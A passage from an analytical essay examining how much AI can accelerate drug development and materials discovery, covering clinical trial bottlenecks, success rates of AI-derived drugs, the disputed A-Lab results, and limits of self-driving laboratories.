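The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to train a model, which can be three months or more. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling about every two weeks. Companies could keep up only if they made most improvements without training a new model from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention upgrading the same model repeatedly and training more efficiently as possible ways to do this, but don't know how far either can go. A training run delays research in the same way as waiting for a cell culture to grow, even though it happens inside a computer.

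### Where the limits move

Some limits disappear when AI takes over the work. At OpenAI, for example, the queue for help with broken experiments nearly disappeared. More often, the limit has moved to the next task that AI does badly, such as judging which result or product is worth having. Such limits may be temporary, since no law of nature requires judgement to be slow. That reasoning doesn't extend to computing power or users' attention, because more thinking doesn't directly produce either.

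Gains so far are also modest in fields that need no clinics or factories. Software releases rose by 30%, and the pace of AI research at one leading company roughly doubled. Much larger gains have come mainly in mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Quick and reliable checking therefore seems to matter at least as much as freedom from physical work. A drug project has neither, so faster experiments alone might not bring it the speed now seen in mathematics.

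Faster AI research could still help the physical fields by giving them better AI. Toner and colleagues found that experts disagree about how well skill at AI research would carry over to other fields. If the resulting systems can learn a new subject from little data and do much of their trial and error in simulations or automated laboratories, they could soon be useful almost everywhere. If they need a great deal of data and slow practice in each field, large effects outside AI companies will lag behind the automation of those companies. One commenter on Davidson's post similarly argued that nobody learns chemistry just by experimenting on computer chips.

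## Drug development

Drug developers spend most of a project finding out whether their first idea about a disease was right, and it usually turns out to be wrong. They can't check an answer in seconds, as a mathematician can with the proof checker Lean.

### From target to approval

A project normally starts with a target, a molecule in the body, usually a protein, that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and adjust it until it is good enough to nominate as a preclinical candidate. After safety tests in animals, the candidate goes into trials in people. Phase 1 mainly checks whether people tolerate the drug and how their bodies absorb and clear it. Phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase 3 repeats that test in a larger group. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

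A&O Shearman's *AI In Life Sciences* (2026) gives the share of drugs that succeed in each phase, using 2024 figures from the data company Citeline. The last column applies those shares to 1,000 drugs entering Phase 1.

| Stage | Share that succeed | Drugs left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47% | 470 |
| Phase 2 | 28% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55% | 72 |
| Approval | 93% | 67 |

(The share for approval follows from the other three and Citeline's overall success rate of 6.7%, a record low.)

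Discovery takes only about the first four years of a decade or more of drug development, according to LifeSciVC's *Evolving Drug Discovery* (2026). For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $671 million for the three trial phases, counting failed drugs and the cost of capital. Epoch AI gives a shorter typical time of eight years for trials and approval together, so any single figure for drugs in general is rough.

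Suppose a drug takes twelve years to reach patients, four of them in discovery. By Amdahl's law, instant discovery would cut the total to eight years, a 1.5-fold speedup.

### What AI has shortened

The best-documented case is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months.

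How much time this saved depends on the comparison. Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster* reports Insilico's own figures, in which 22 candidates nominated from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the usual time at four to five years. The time saved on rentosertib was therefore between one and three and a half years. Insilico's average also leaves out projects that never produced a candidate, although those take up chemists' time too.

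Large drug companies now report similar gains. Novo Nordisk says AI has cut the rounds of designing, making and testing a molecule from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). That reduces the total from about 64 weeks to 12. Cutting the number of rounds saves more time than shortening each one, since three rounds at the old speed would take 24 weeks and eight at the new speed would take 32. Yudkowsky and Soares need this sort of evidence because it suggests that better design can replace experiments. But it comes from a company describing its own work, and from a part of chemistry where laboratories already have quick tests and plenty of past results.

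Time savings are rarer later in the process. Sanofi told the same reporters that AI helped it skip a dose-selection study for the asthma drug lunsekimig, saving at least a year. Skipping one such study can save as much time as all of Novo Nordisk's faster rounds.

Rentosertib's history shows how long the rest of development takes. It entered Phase 1 in 2021. The next trial was a Phase 2a study of 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is encouraging, but the trial mainly tested safety, and each group was small because the patients were split among several doses and a placebo. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that worsens over years.

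Phase 3 began on 9 September 2026, when doctors in Beijing gave the first patient a dose. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the lead investigator expects approval three to four years after that if all goes well. The official trial register lists the main results as due at the end of October 2029, so 2030 looks like the earliest realistic date for approval. If approval comes then, trials and review will have taken about nine years, compared with eighteen months for discovery.

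### How AI-derived drugs do in trials

A drug that reaches trials sooner is more useful if it is also more likely to pass them. The most quoted evidence is a 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 AI-generated molecules had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023 and 21 of them had succeeded, a rate of 88% compared with 40 to 65% historically. With only 24 molecules, though, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

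Later counts are a little lower. Heffernan cites an analysis of 129 AI-enabled drugs that had entered trials by March 2026, which found a Phase 1 success rate of 77.8%. IQVIA (2026), a health data company, found a rate of 75% at small companies over the latest three years. IQVIA's comparison is the fairest because it compared these drugs with others from companies of the same size that didn't use AI, and it still found an advantage for the AI-enabled drugs.

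Phase 2 results are harder to interpret. BCG found that about 40% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded, on an even smaller sample. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, considers this in line with traditional rates and concludes that AI hasn't yet made drugs more likely to work. But Citeline's rate for the whole industry is 28%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* similarly reports that 45% of drugs at AI-focused companies advance from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. So AI either has made no difference in Phase 2 or has raised success by about half, depending on which historical rate is used for comparison. There are too few results to tell which, and advancement is an imperfect measure of success because a small company with one drug has a strong incentive to continue after a weak result that a large company would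 treat as a failure.

All these figures share some weaknesses. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely. Some apply it when AI helped to find a starting molecule, and others only when it guided the whole search. Many of the results also come from company announcements, which are more likely to report good news than bad. Andreas Bender, a drug discovery researcher, and his colleagues add that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are rarer. Some of the Phase 1 advantage may therefore come from the choice of projects rather than the use of AI.

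Drugs designed with the help of software can also go without the AI label, so whether AI has already produced an approved drug depends partly on what counts as AI. Schrödinger, a software company, helped invent a psoriasis pill that now awaits an FDA decision, and its chief executive says people overlooked such work because the company wasn't calling it AI. In September 2026 the FDA approved lirafugratinib, a bile duct cancer drug from Relay Therapeutics, whose design platform combines machine learning with experiments.

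There have also been failures. Bilodeau (2026) notes in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that a drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics developed using AI, did not get past an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists others, including a Recursion drug that showed limited benefit. Single failures prove little in an industry where more than 90% of drugs fail, and rentosertib's progress also proves little by itself.

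The most optimistic figure, which covers the whole development process, comes from a Goldman Sachs analysis described in Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?*. Roughly 100 AI-developed candidates had a success rate of about 10%, compared with 6% historically. Hardly any of these drugs have finished Phase 3, however, so the estimate must depend heavily on assumptions about the remaining stages.

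The pattern of better Phase 1 results and unchanged Phase 2 results, if it holds up, fits the earlier distinction between a wrong molecule and a wrong biological idea. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule and Phase 2 tests the idea.

### Where an improvement is worth most

In *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Bender and his colleagues (2026) modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and chance of success at each stage of development. They found that raising clinical success, especially around Phase 2, had the greatest effect. They called the evidence so far of AI's effect in the clinic "disappointingly limited". Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, describes the analysis in *AI in Drug R&D*.

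Suppose a drug candidate costs $20 million to find and prepare, $15 million to take through Phase 1, $40 million through Phase 2 and $150 million through Phase 3. These costs are invented and leave out the cost of capital. At Citeline's success rates, one approved drug then costs about $1.1 billion, because the company has to pay for roughly 15 candidates to get it. The table shows the effect of improving one factor at a time by a fifth.

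| Improvement of one fifth | Saving per approved drug |
|---|---|
| Cheaper discovery | 5% |
| Cheaper Phase 1 | 4% |
| Cheaper Phase 2 | 5% |
| Cheaper Phase 3 | 5% |
| Fewer failures in Phase 1 | 9% |
| Fewer failures in Phase 2 | 25% |
| Fewer failures in Phase 3 | 14% |

Improving Phase 2 saves by far the most because 72% of drugs fail there. Preventing a fifth of those failures raises the success rate from 28% to about 42%, so the company needs a third fewer candidates for each approval. The ranking depends on how an equal improvement is defined. If each phase's success rate rose by a fifth instead, Phase 3 would save 17% and Phase 2 only 12%, because the company has already paid for every earlier stage when a drug fails in Phase 3. On either definition, reducing failures in the later trials saves more than making discovery cheaper.

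Much AI work still goes into discovery, particularly finding molecules that bind to a target. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under the streetlight. Chemists have recorded more than a million compounds that act on some biological target, which gives AI plenty of data to learn from, but only a few thousand have become marketed drugs. Binding is one of many requirements. The compound also has to reach the right tissue at a sufficient dose, stay there long enough and not affect anything else.

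### Tests that predict what happens in patients

To reduce Phase 2 failures, researchers would need tests with higher predictive validity, meaning tests that better forecast what a drug does in people. Scannell's work, described earlier, showed that even a slightly better test can be very valuable. Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug company insitro, explains why such tests are hard to find.

Koller divides drug discovery into three tasks: finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and matching the drug to patients. AI has made most of its visible progress on the second. Koller argues that companies are getting good at making drugs, but that the drugs often act on the wrong mechanism. In a review of the evidence, Koller also acknowledges that a drug can fail in Phase 2 because too little of it reached its target or because the trial was badly run. A failure therefore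 doesn't always mean that the mechanism was wrong.

Koller thinks the data biologists already have don't contain the right drug targets, so even a very clever AI couldn't find them there. A collection may hold measurements of hundreds of millions of single cells, but they come from relatively few kinds of intervention in relatively few kinds of cell. The number of unmeasured conditions multiplies with every extra dose, time point and combination of interventions. The diseases with the slowest progress are also often unique to humans, so data from other species help less than they helped AlphaFold, which learned from proteins that many organisms share. DeBardeleben also argues that measurements are missing, but Koller explains better which ones.

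The same gap between finding something and knowing what it does appears outside medicine. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. A researcher who had trained in Copenhagen said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. CNN reported in October 2026 that the system's function was still unknown. The search used sequences that other people had already collected, but to find out what the enzymes do, somebody has to make them and test them in cells.

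Koller suggests that researchers could build models of particular diseases without first mapping all of biology, using new measurements of how human cells respond to changes. Shaywitz adds that a test can forecast a disease without explaining it. The test might use human genetics or an unexplained pattern found by AI, as long as the early signal reliably predicts the patient's later health.

Proving that link is slow because researchers need cases in which they know both the early signal and the eventual result, and each case may take a full trial. For a disease with only three completed trials, they can compare a drug's effect on the signal with its effect on patients only three times. When Shaywitz worked on such biomarkers at Merck nearly twenty years ago, colleagues needed a great deal of evidence before they would stop a project because of one. Regulators demand much more before they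 accept a biomarker as a substitute for measuring patients' health. Insilico says rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", but nobody knows whether people whose readings fall will live longer.

Osteoporosis researchers already have a good animal test for new drugs. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and they respond to drugs in much the same way. Partly for this reason, 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases, according to Asimov Press. Yet companies have only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development. The test makes success more likely, but a typical Phase 3 osteoporosis trial still needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion.

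### Whether a trial could take one year

In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei suggested that as AI designs better drugs, trials would become much faster and might take a year. Asimov Press replied that a trial's chance of success and its speed are separate variables.

The reply then distinguishes large, late trials, which mainly confirm that a drug works, from small, early trials, which show how a drug behaves in people. A company has to run the late trials however confident it is in the drug. AI needs much more human data from early trials before its predictions could approach certainty, because its training data now come mostly from cells and animals. Progress might therefore require more early trials for some years.

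A drug with a larger effect can be tested in a shorter trial, as Amodei had argued in his essay, though Asimov Press is right that confidence doesn't shorten a trial. In a hypothetical osteoporosis trial with 4,000 people, half of them on the drug, 2% of those on placebo break a bone each year. If the drug prevents a quarter of fractures, then by the standard formula the trial would need about 380 fractures for an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, which would take more than five years. If the drug prevents half of all fractures, the trial would need only about 65 and could report after roughly 13 months.

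A drug that is certain to prevent a quarter of fractures still takes five years to prove, while one with an even chance of working takes one year if its effect is large enough. Amodei's forecast depends on AI finding much stronger drugs. That may happen for diseases that have no good treatment. It is less likely where patients already have a decent drug, because a new one must improve on it, and the difference is usually small.

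Even a very effective drug has to be tested on many people to reveal rare side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, doctors would have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A regulator could accept a smaller trial and keep monitoring patients after approval, which makes much more sense for a deadly disease than for a mild one.

The other way to shorten follow-up is to use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome patients care about. For example, doctors can see a tumour shrink long before they can show that patients live longer. Regulators approved lirafugratinib because tumours shrank in 46% of patients in a trial of 116 people with no comparison group.

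| What takes the time | What could shorten it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | More hospitals, or a larger effect, so that fewer patients are enough | Some diseases have few patients |
| Following patients | Surrogate endpoints, or a larger effect | Slow diseases and late side effects |
| Contracts, reviews and gaps between phases | Simpler rules, and phases that overlap | Time for a regulator to judge the results |

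Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial shows how the first two rows add up. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, but the main results aren't due until almost 38 months after the first dose. If the last patient also needs a full year, the plan allows about 26 months for recruitment. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports a target of 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals, so each hospital has to find about seven, or roughly one every four months. Doubling the number of hospitals would save about a year if each recruited at the same rate. This wouldn't require AI to understand fibrosis any better, but somebody would have to pay for the extra sites and persuade them to take part.

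This trial would take more than a year even with instant recruitment, because the treatment alone lasts a year. The trial measures whether the drug slows the yearly loss of breath, and a shorter treatment period would make that harder to detect.

Investors who pay for trials disagree about what AI can do for drug development. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital says AI will probably help with statistics and writing FDA documents, but not with setting up and enrolling trials at hundreds of sites. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners wants regulatory reform as well as more data about biology. The Covid-19 vaccines showed that companies and regulators can cut much of the waiting between trial phases when they have to. Neither investor estimates how much time would be saved in ordinary trials.

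Trial length also affects which diseases companies work on, because a shorter trial leaves more years of sales before the patent expires. Asimov Press cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. If AI produces many more good candidates but trials take as long as they do now, money will probably go to diseases with quick results, and a drug for ageing that needs decades of follow-up will have to wait for a better endpoint.

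Amodei has since made a looser claim, saying at Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 that clinical trials and experiments would still take time but that AI could speed them up substantially. Few of his critics would dispute that. His earlier figure of one year is believable for a drug with a strong effect on a disease that changes within weeks, but not for osteoporosis or ageing.

### More candidates, about the same number of drugs

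If discovery speeds up while trials stay slow, drug candidates should accumulate while waiting for trials. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* notes that the number of drugs in development has doubled, yet the FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, about as many as in other recent years. Formation Bio concludes that discovery was never the main bottleneck.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. A drug approved in 2024 probably entered trials in the middle of the 2010s, when the pipeline was much smaller, so some of the pipeline's growth has not had time to produce approvals. The size of the pipeline also depends on how long drugs stay in it. If companies start 1,000 projects a year, they have 10,000 under way when each lasts ten years and 12,000 when each lasts twelve. Development times have grown and, according to IQVIA, now match the longest of the past decade. Citeline's record-low success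 rate is better evidence, because it shows that a growing share of the drugs that enter trials fail.

Crowding may be part of the reason. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets* (2026) counts 37 targets with 50 or more drugs each. These make up about 2% of all targets under study but account for roughly a quarter of the pipeline. The number of new targets entering development each year has fallen sharply, according to Koller. A company that pursues a popular target takes less scientific risk, but its drug may work and still fail commercially because competitors reached the market first.

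Bruce Booth, a biotech investor at Atlas Venture, expects AI to make this worse. In an October 2026 essay, which Pearlman describes, Booth argues that AI lets small teams do molecular design that used to require a large company. The models learn from known targets and known chemistry and predict poorly outside them, so the new candidates cluster around the same targets and chemistry. Booth already counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. They will compete for toxicology laboratories, manufacturing capacity and trial patients, and he expects the industry's productivity to fall for three to five years before it recovers.

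Booth borrows the idea from a 2001 report by Lehman Brothers and McKinsey. Osborne wrote at the time that its title warned of "indigestion" in drug pipelines until the new biology of the genome matured. Productivity did decline for years afterwards, but it had been declining since long before anyone sequenced the genome, a trend known as Eroom's law. The report's correct prediction therefore isn't strong evidence for its reasoning.

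AI can't have caused much of the present crowding. L.E.K.'s figures imply a pipeline of at least 7,400 drugs, and only 129 AI-enabled drugs were in trials in the March 2026 count, up from about 117 eight months earlier. But the discovery gains at large companies are recent, and some people closer to the work share Booth's worry. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the AI company Bioptimus, said in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that too many candidates will reach trials, which already struggle to find enough patients.

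Booth is mainly concerned with returns on investment, and he grants that patients could still gain if the best of a hundred similar drugs wins. But patients would lose if those trials took up hospitals and volunteers needed to test a drug for a neglected disease. A company with better predictions could help avoid this shortage by testing fewer drugs, but each company gains from running its own trial, regardless of how long others then have to wait for theirs.

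Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, has given one of the few numerical forecasts for both the speed of drug development and its success rate. Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* reports his view that within a decade AI could cut average development time from 12 years to about eight. He also hopes it can raise the share of drugs that win approval after entering trials from 8% to 12%.

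Shortening every stage by a third would get a given drug to patients four years sooner. If companies kept as many projects under way as now, they could also start 1.5 times as many a year. Combined with a success rate 1.5 times as high, this would raise annual approvals in the United States to 2.25 times the current number, from about 50 to around 110. That is far short of the tenfold speed-up Amodei expects in biology, and companies would still have to recruit trial patients about 1.5 times as fast as they do today.

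## Materials and chemistry

Materials research should be easier to speed up than drug development, at least until the material has to last for years inside a product. A chemist looking for a better battery material can often make and measure a sample within days, and doesn't need to recruit patients.

### From a predicted structure to a usable material

Many projects now start with a predicted crystal structure, which specifies the elements in a compound and where each atom sits. A computer compares the structure's energy with that of other compounds made from the same elements. If no mixture of those compounds has a lower energy, the structure counts as stable. The predictions in the large databases assume a temperature of absolute zero and don't include methods for making the compounds.

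Someone then has to make the compound, identify what came out of the furnace or flask, and measure whether it conducts, glows or resists heat as hoped. A manufacturer has to learn to produce it by the tonne, and customers or regulators have to qualify it before it goes into a car or an aircraft.

Coley (2026), in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, calls the distance between designing a molecule and testing it the "execution gap". Many molecules take months or years to synthesise, and those that AI scores highest often underperform once made. AI-written recipes also leave out a lot of detail, and Coley compares them to the classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a sandwich. Powders stick, some liquids are too thick to handle easily, and chemists can be unsure what a reaction produced even when it succeeds.

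AI could learn from old synthesis recipes, but they are scattered through a century of journals, textbooks and footnotes, according to WashU's *Some assembly required, with machine learning* (2026). *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) adds that published papers overwhelmingly report the routes that worked. A model trained on them therefore has very few examples of failure to learn from.

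### Seventeen days at the A-Lab

In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its AI system GNoME had predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a critique by the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who found little evidence that the predicted compounds were new, credible and useful all at once.

Researchers at Berkeley built a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, to make predicted compounds without human help. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Software trained on published recipes suggests which powders to mix and how hot to bake them. Robot arms mix and bake the powders, then put the product in an X-ray machine. If less than half of the product is the intended compound, the software tries another recipe.

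The A-Lab team originally reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Even at that pace, the lab would need nearly 1,800 years to try every crystal on GNoME's list.

The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, which software compares with the patterns expected from known and predicted structures. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked these identifications and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

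Leeman and colleagues' main objection was that the predictions ignored disorder. A predicted structure gives each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two elements often share positions at random, as sodium and potassium do in a mixed salt. They judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. They also found that the software's fits to the X-ray patterns were unreliable, and that a mixture of known compounds often explained a pattern better.

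In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and lowered the count of successes to 36 out of 57 targets. Another four results were inconclusive, and they removed one target because the software's training data had included it by mistake.

The correction largely concedes the point about novelty, but it doesn't settle whether the A-Lab made its intended materials. Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would often call it a different, known material. Brown, Soni and colleagues (2026) still repeat the original claim of 41 new compounds in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*.

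The limit on the A-Lab's claim of discovery was identifying what its robots had made. The robots tried 353 recipes in 17 days, but a corrected account of the products took more than two years to publish. Making the compounds was also difficult. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target, and 11 of the 17 targets that the lab never obtained involved reactions that were too slow. The lab held its samples at full heat for only four hours. Researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and baking them at higher temperatures.

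### How often predicted compounds form

A smaller test by hand suggests that many predictions are wrong. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) melted ingredients together with an electric arc to try to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable.

| What formed | Targets |
|---|---|
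| The predicted structure, or another ordered structure of the same composition | 8 |
| A solid in which elements share positions at random | 11 |
| A mixture of other compounds | 11 |
| Something the team couldn't identify | 4 |

The team learned only from a later literature search that three of the eight were already known. By the strictest standard, which requires an ordered compound with a previously unreported composition, the 34 attempts yielded three new materials.

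Identification was an obstacle in about seven cases, which were the four unknown products and three disordered ones that might have had the predicted structure. In two of the disordered products, it was unclear how the iron and cobalt atoms were arranged. The two elements scatter X-rays almost identically, so the peaks that would reveal any order are at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak. In most of the other failures, the measurement was clear enough to show that the predicted structure hadn't formed.

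Better selection could have avoided much of this work. Di Gianluca and colleagues applied three checks to their targets. The structure had to lie below the stability threshold in one of the databases, its atoms had to stay in place when a simulation displaced them slightly, and an AI model had to give it less than a 20% chance of disorder. Eleven targets passed, and eight of them formed. None of the other 23 did. The checks would have avoided two thirds of the experiments without losing any successes, the kind of reduction Yudkowsky and Soares expect from better thinking. However, the team devised the checks after seeing the results, so they still need to be tested on new targets.

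Success also depends on how well chemists understand the family of compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one group that made 15 of the 16 compounds it had predicted, all in a single well-studied family. Another group looked for sulphides and selenides in combinations of elements with no known three-element compound, and made none of its 15 candidates.

### How a self-driving laboratory works

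The A-Lab is one of many self-driving laboratories, which all repeat roughly the same loop:

1. People set a goal, such as a brighter crystal, and the range of ingredients, temperatures and times to explore.
2. Software picks a recipe. Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model estimates the result of each untested recipe and how uncertain that estimate is. The software then favours recipes that look promising or that would reduce the uncertainty most.
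3. Robots make the sample.
4. Instruments measure it, and software interprets the measurement.
5. The software updates its model with the result and picks the next recipe.

The experimental loop can run very quickly if the chemistry is fast. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, a system that makes light-emitting crystals in tiny flowing droplets. It ran 120 experiments in 12 hours.

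In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) describe a version of the A-Lab that they built inside a sealed, nitrogen-filled box, for compounds that air would spoil. Robots spend about 76 minutes on each sample, but the heating cycle that bakes the powder takes 21 hours on average. Even if the robots worked instantly, a single sample would be ready only 6% sooner.

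Fei and colleagues run two furnaces, each holding up to six samples that need the same heating. At full capacity, the 352 samples in their study would take about 26 days to bake, compared with about ten months one at a time. A third furnace could raise throughput by up to half, but each result would still take nearly a day. With large batches, the software also has to choose as many as 12 recipes before it has a result from any of them, so it can't use the first result to improve the second recipe.

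People still do some of the work. In the sealed version, they seal samples for the X-ray machine by hand. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed.

The Berkeley researchers have also changed how they identify products. In July 2026, Walters and colleagues published the results of baking every possible pair of 46 common powders, 1,035 reactions in all, including the ones that failed. They used the program described in *Dara* (2025), which searches for every plausible combination of compounds behind an X-ray pattern and lists the alternatives when the pattern doesn't distinguish between them. Human experts then checked all 1,950 analyses. If each check took ten minutes, the checking would take about 325 hours, compared with about 180 hours for the X-ray scans.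 The robots have produced the record of failed reactions that the literature lacks, but the A-Lab team still relies on people to identify the products.

### Measured gains and what they are measured against

A self-driving laboratory can save time by doing each experiment faster or by needing fewer of them. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that these laboratories need fewer experiments. Its main measure is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. The median across published comparisons was 6.

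The acceleration factor is usually measured against picking recipes at random. A random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one of the best 1% of recipes, and an acceleration factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12. A good chemist doesn't pick recipes at random, so the gain over an expert is probably smaller, but few studies have measured it. Many of the comparisons also replay old data instead of running new experiments. But the factor tends to rise with the number of ingredients and settings that vary, and people find searches with many variables hardest to plan.

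| Laboratory or study | Reported gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Adesiji and colleagues' review | 6 times fewer experiments (median) | Mostly random choice |
| AdaCarbon, for making and testing electrodes | 3 times faster | The same work by hand |
| ARES, for growing carbon nanotubes | Up to 100 times the throughput | Conventional experiments |
| Fei and colleagues' sealed laboratory | 4 times the success rate | Its own first 75 samples |

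The figures for AdaCarbon and ARES come from Brown and colleagues. The last row is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. Of the samples that AI agents proposed, one of the first 75 succeeded (1.33%), compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). Even if the agents hadn't improved, at least four of the five successes would fall in the later group about one time in five.

Other studies measure how good the best result is after a fixed number of experiments. In *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026), two guided searches were expected, after 100 rounds, to find results 1.8 and 2 times as good as those of a random search. That is a useful gain in quality, but it doesn't mean the work took half as long.

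The savings from running fewer experiments and from running each one faster multiply where both apply. A laboratory that needed a sixth of the experiments and did each in a third of the time would finish 18 times as fast. But with a 21-hour furnace cycle, the laboratory can make only the first saving. Scientific American puts the A-Lab's pace at roughly 100 times a human researcher's but doesn't explain the comparison. A figure that large can only refer to throughput, since a human researcher's furnace heats powder just as fast.

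When a measurement is the slow step, Brown and colleagues recommend replacing it with a faster one that correlates with the result that matters, and say that few laboratories do this. The risk, as with biomarkers in medicine, is that the software may find a material that does well only on the faster test.

Coley calls today's autonomous laboratories "fenced-in explorers" because they can pursue only the hypotheses they have the equipment to test. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) finds autonomous work especially hard to expand where materials need high temperatures or many processing steps. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a company that builds AI for science, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence, not throughput. If Beam is right, running today's autonomous laboratories faster will mostly improve familiar materials,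 and the larger gains will have to come from AI that decides what to look for.

### Making it by the tonne

A recipe that works for a few grams can fail in a factory. A vessel ten times as wide has 1,000 times the volume but only 100 times the surface area. Each litre then has a tenth as much surface through which to lose heat, so a reaction that stayed cool in a flask may overheat. Factories also use cheaper, less pure ingredients, and their product has to come out the same every day.

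Self-driving laboratories have begun to address the problem of scaling up production. Xu and colleagues report that Rainbow, which makes nanocrystals, carried out 3,648 syntheses and scaled up production 30-fold. That is encouraging, though going from grams to tonnes requires a million-fold increase. Brown and colleagues switched their laboratory from spin coating to spray coating, which is easier to do on a large scale, so the recipes it finds need less rework later.

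*AI Could Help Bridge Valley of Death for New Materials* (Dreves, 2025) reports on a workshop where more than 50 specialists proposed "born-qualified" materials, for which researchers consider cost and manufacturing from the earliest stage. AI could help by ruling out recipes that would be too expensive to manufacture, but it can't do much about the supply of ingredients. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the best magnets need rare earth elements such as neodymium, which few places supply.

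### Proving that it lasts

New materials take 20 years on average to get from the laboratory into use, according to IFP's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), which gives no source for the figure. The White House's 2011 paper launching the Materials Genome Initiative gave a similar range of 10 to 20 years. Its example was the lithium-ion battery, conceived in the mid-1970s but not widely used until the late 1990s. If discovery takes five of the 20 years, then by Amdahl's law instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.33 times as fast.

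IFP expects laboratory testing to become the main bottleneck as AI proposes more materials. That is probably true of discovery, but qualifying a material that must carry a load or hold a charge for years can take longer than all the laboratory work.

For the most critical aircraft parts, the standard American handbook of design strengths for metals generally requires about 100 measurements on metal from ten production batches. A laboratory can't supply production batches, so qualification has to wait until a mill is already making the alloy. Metals also creep, which means they stretch slowly under load at high temperature. Designers of power-plant boilers want to know what stress a steel can bear for 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years.

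Engineers avoid waiting that long for every new alloy by testing at a higher temperature or stress, where damage builds up faster, and extrapolating. As a rule of thumb, many chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise. A plastic part kept 40°C above its working temperature would then age 16 times as fast, so ten years of ageing would take seven and a half months. The method fails if the heat causes a kind of damage that would never occur in use, or hides one that would.

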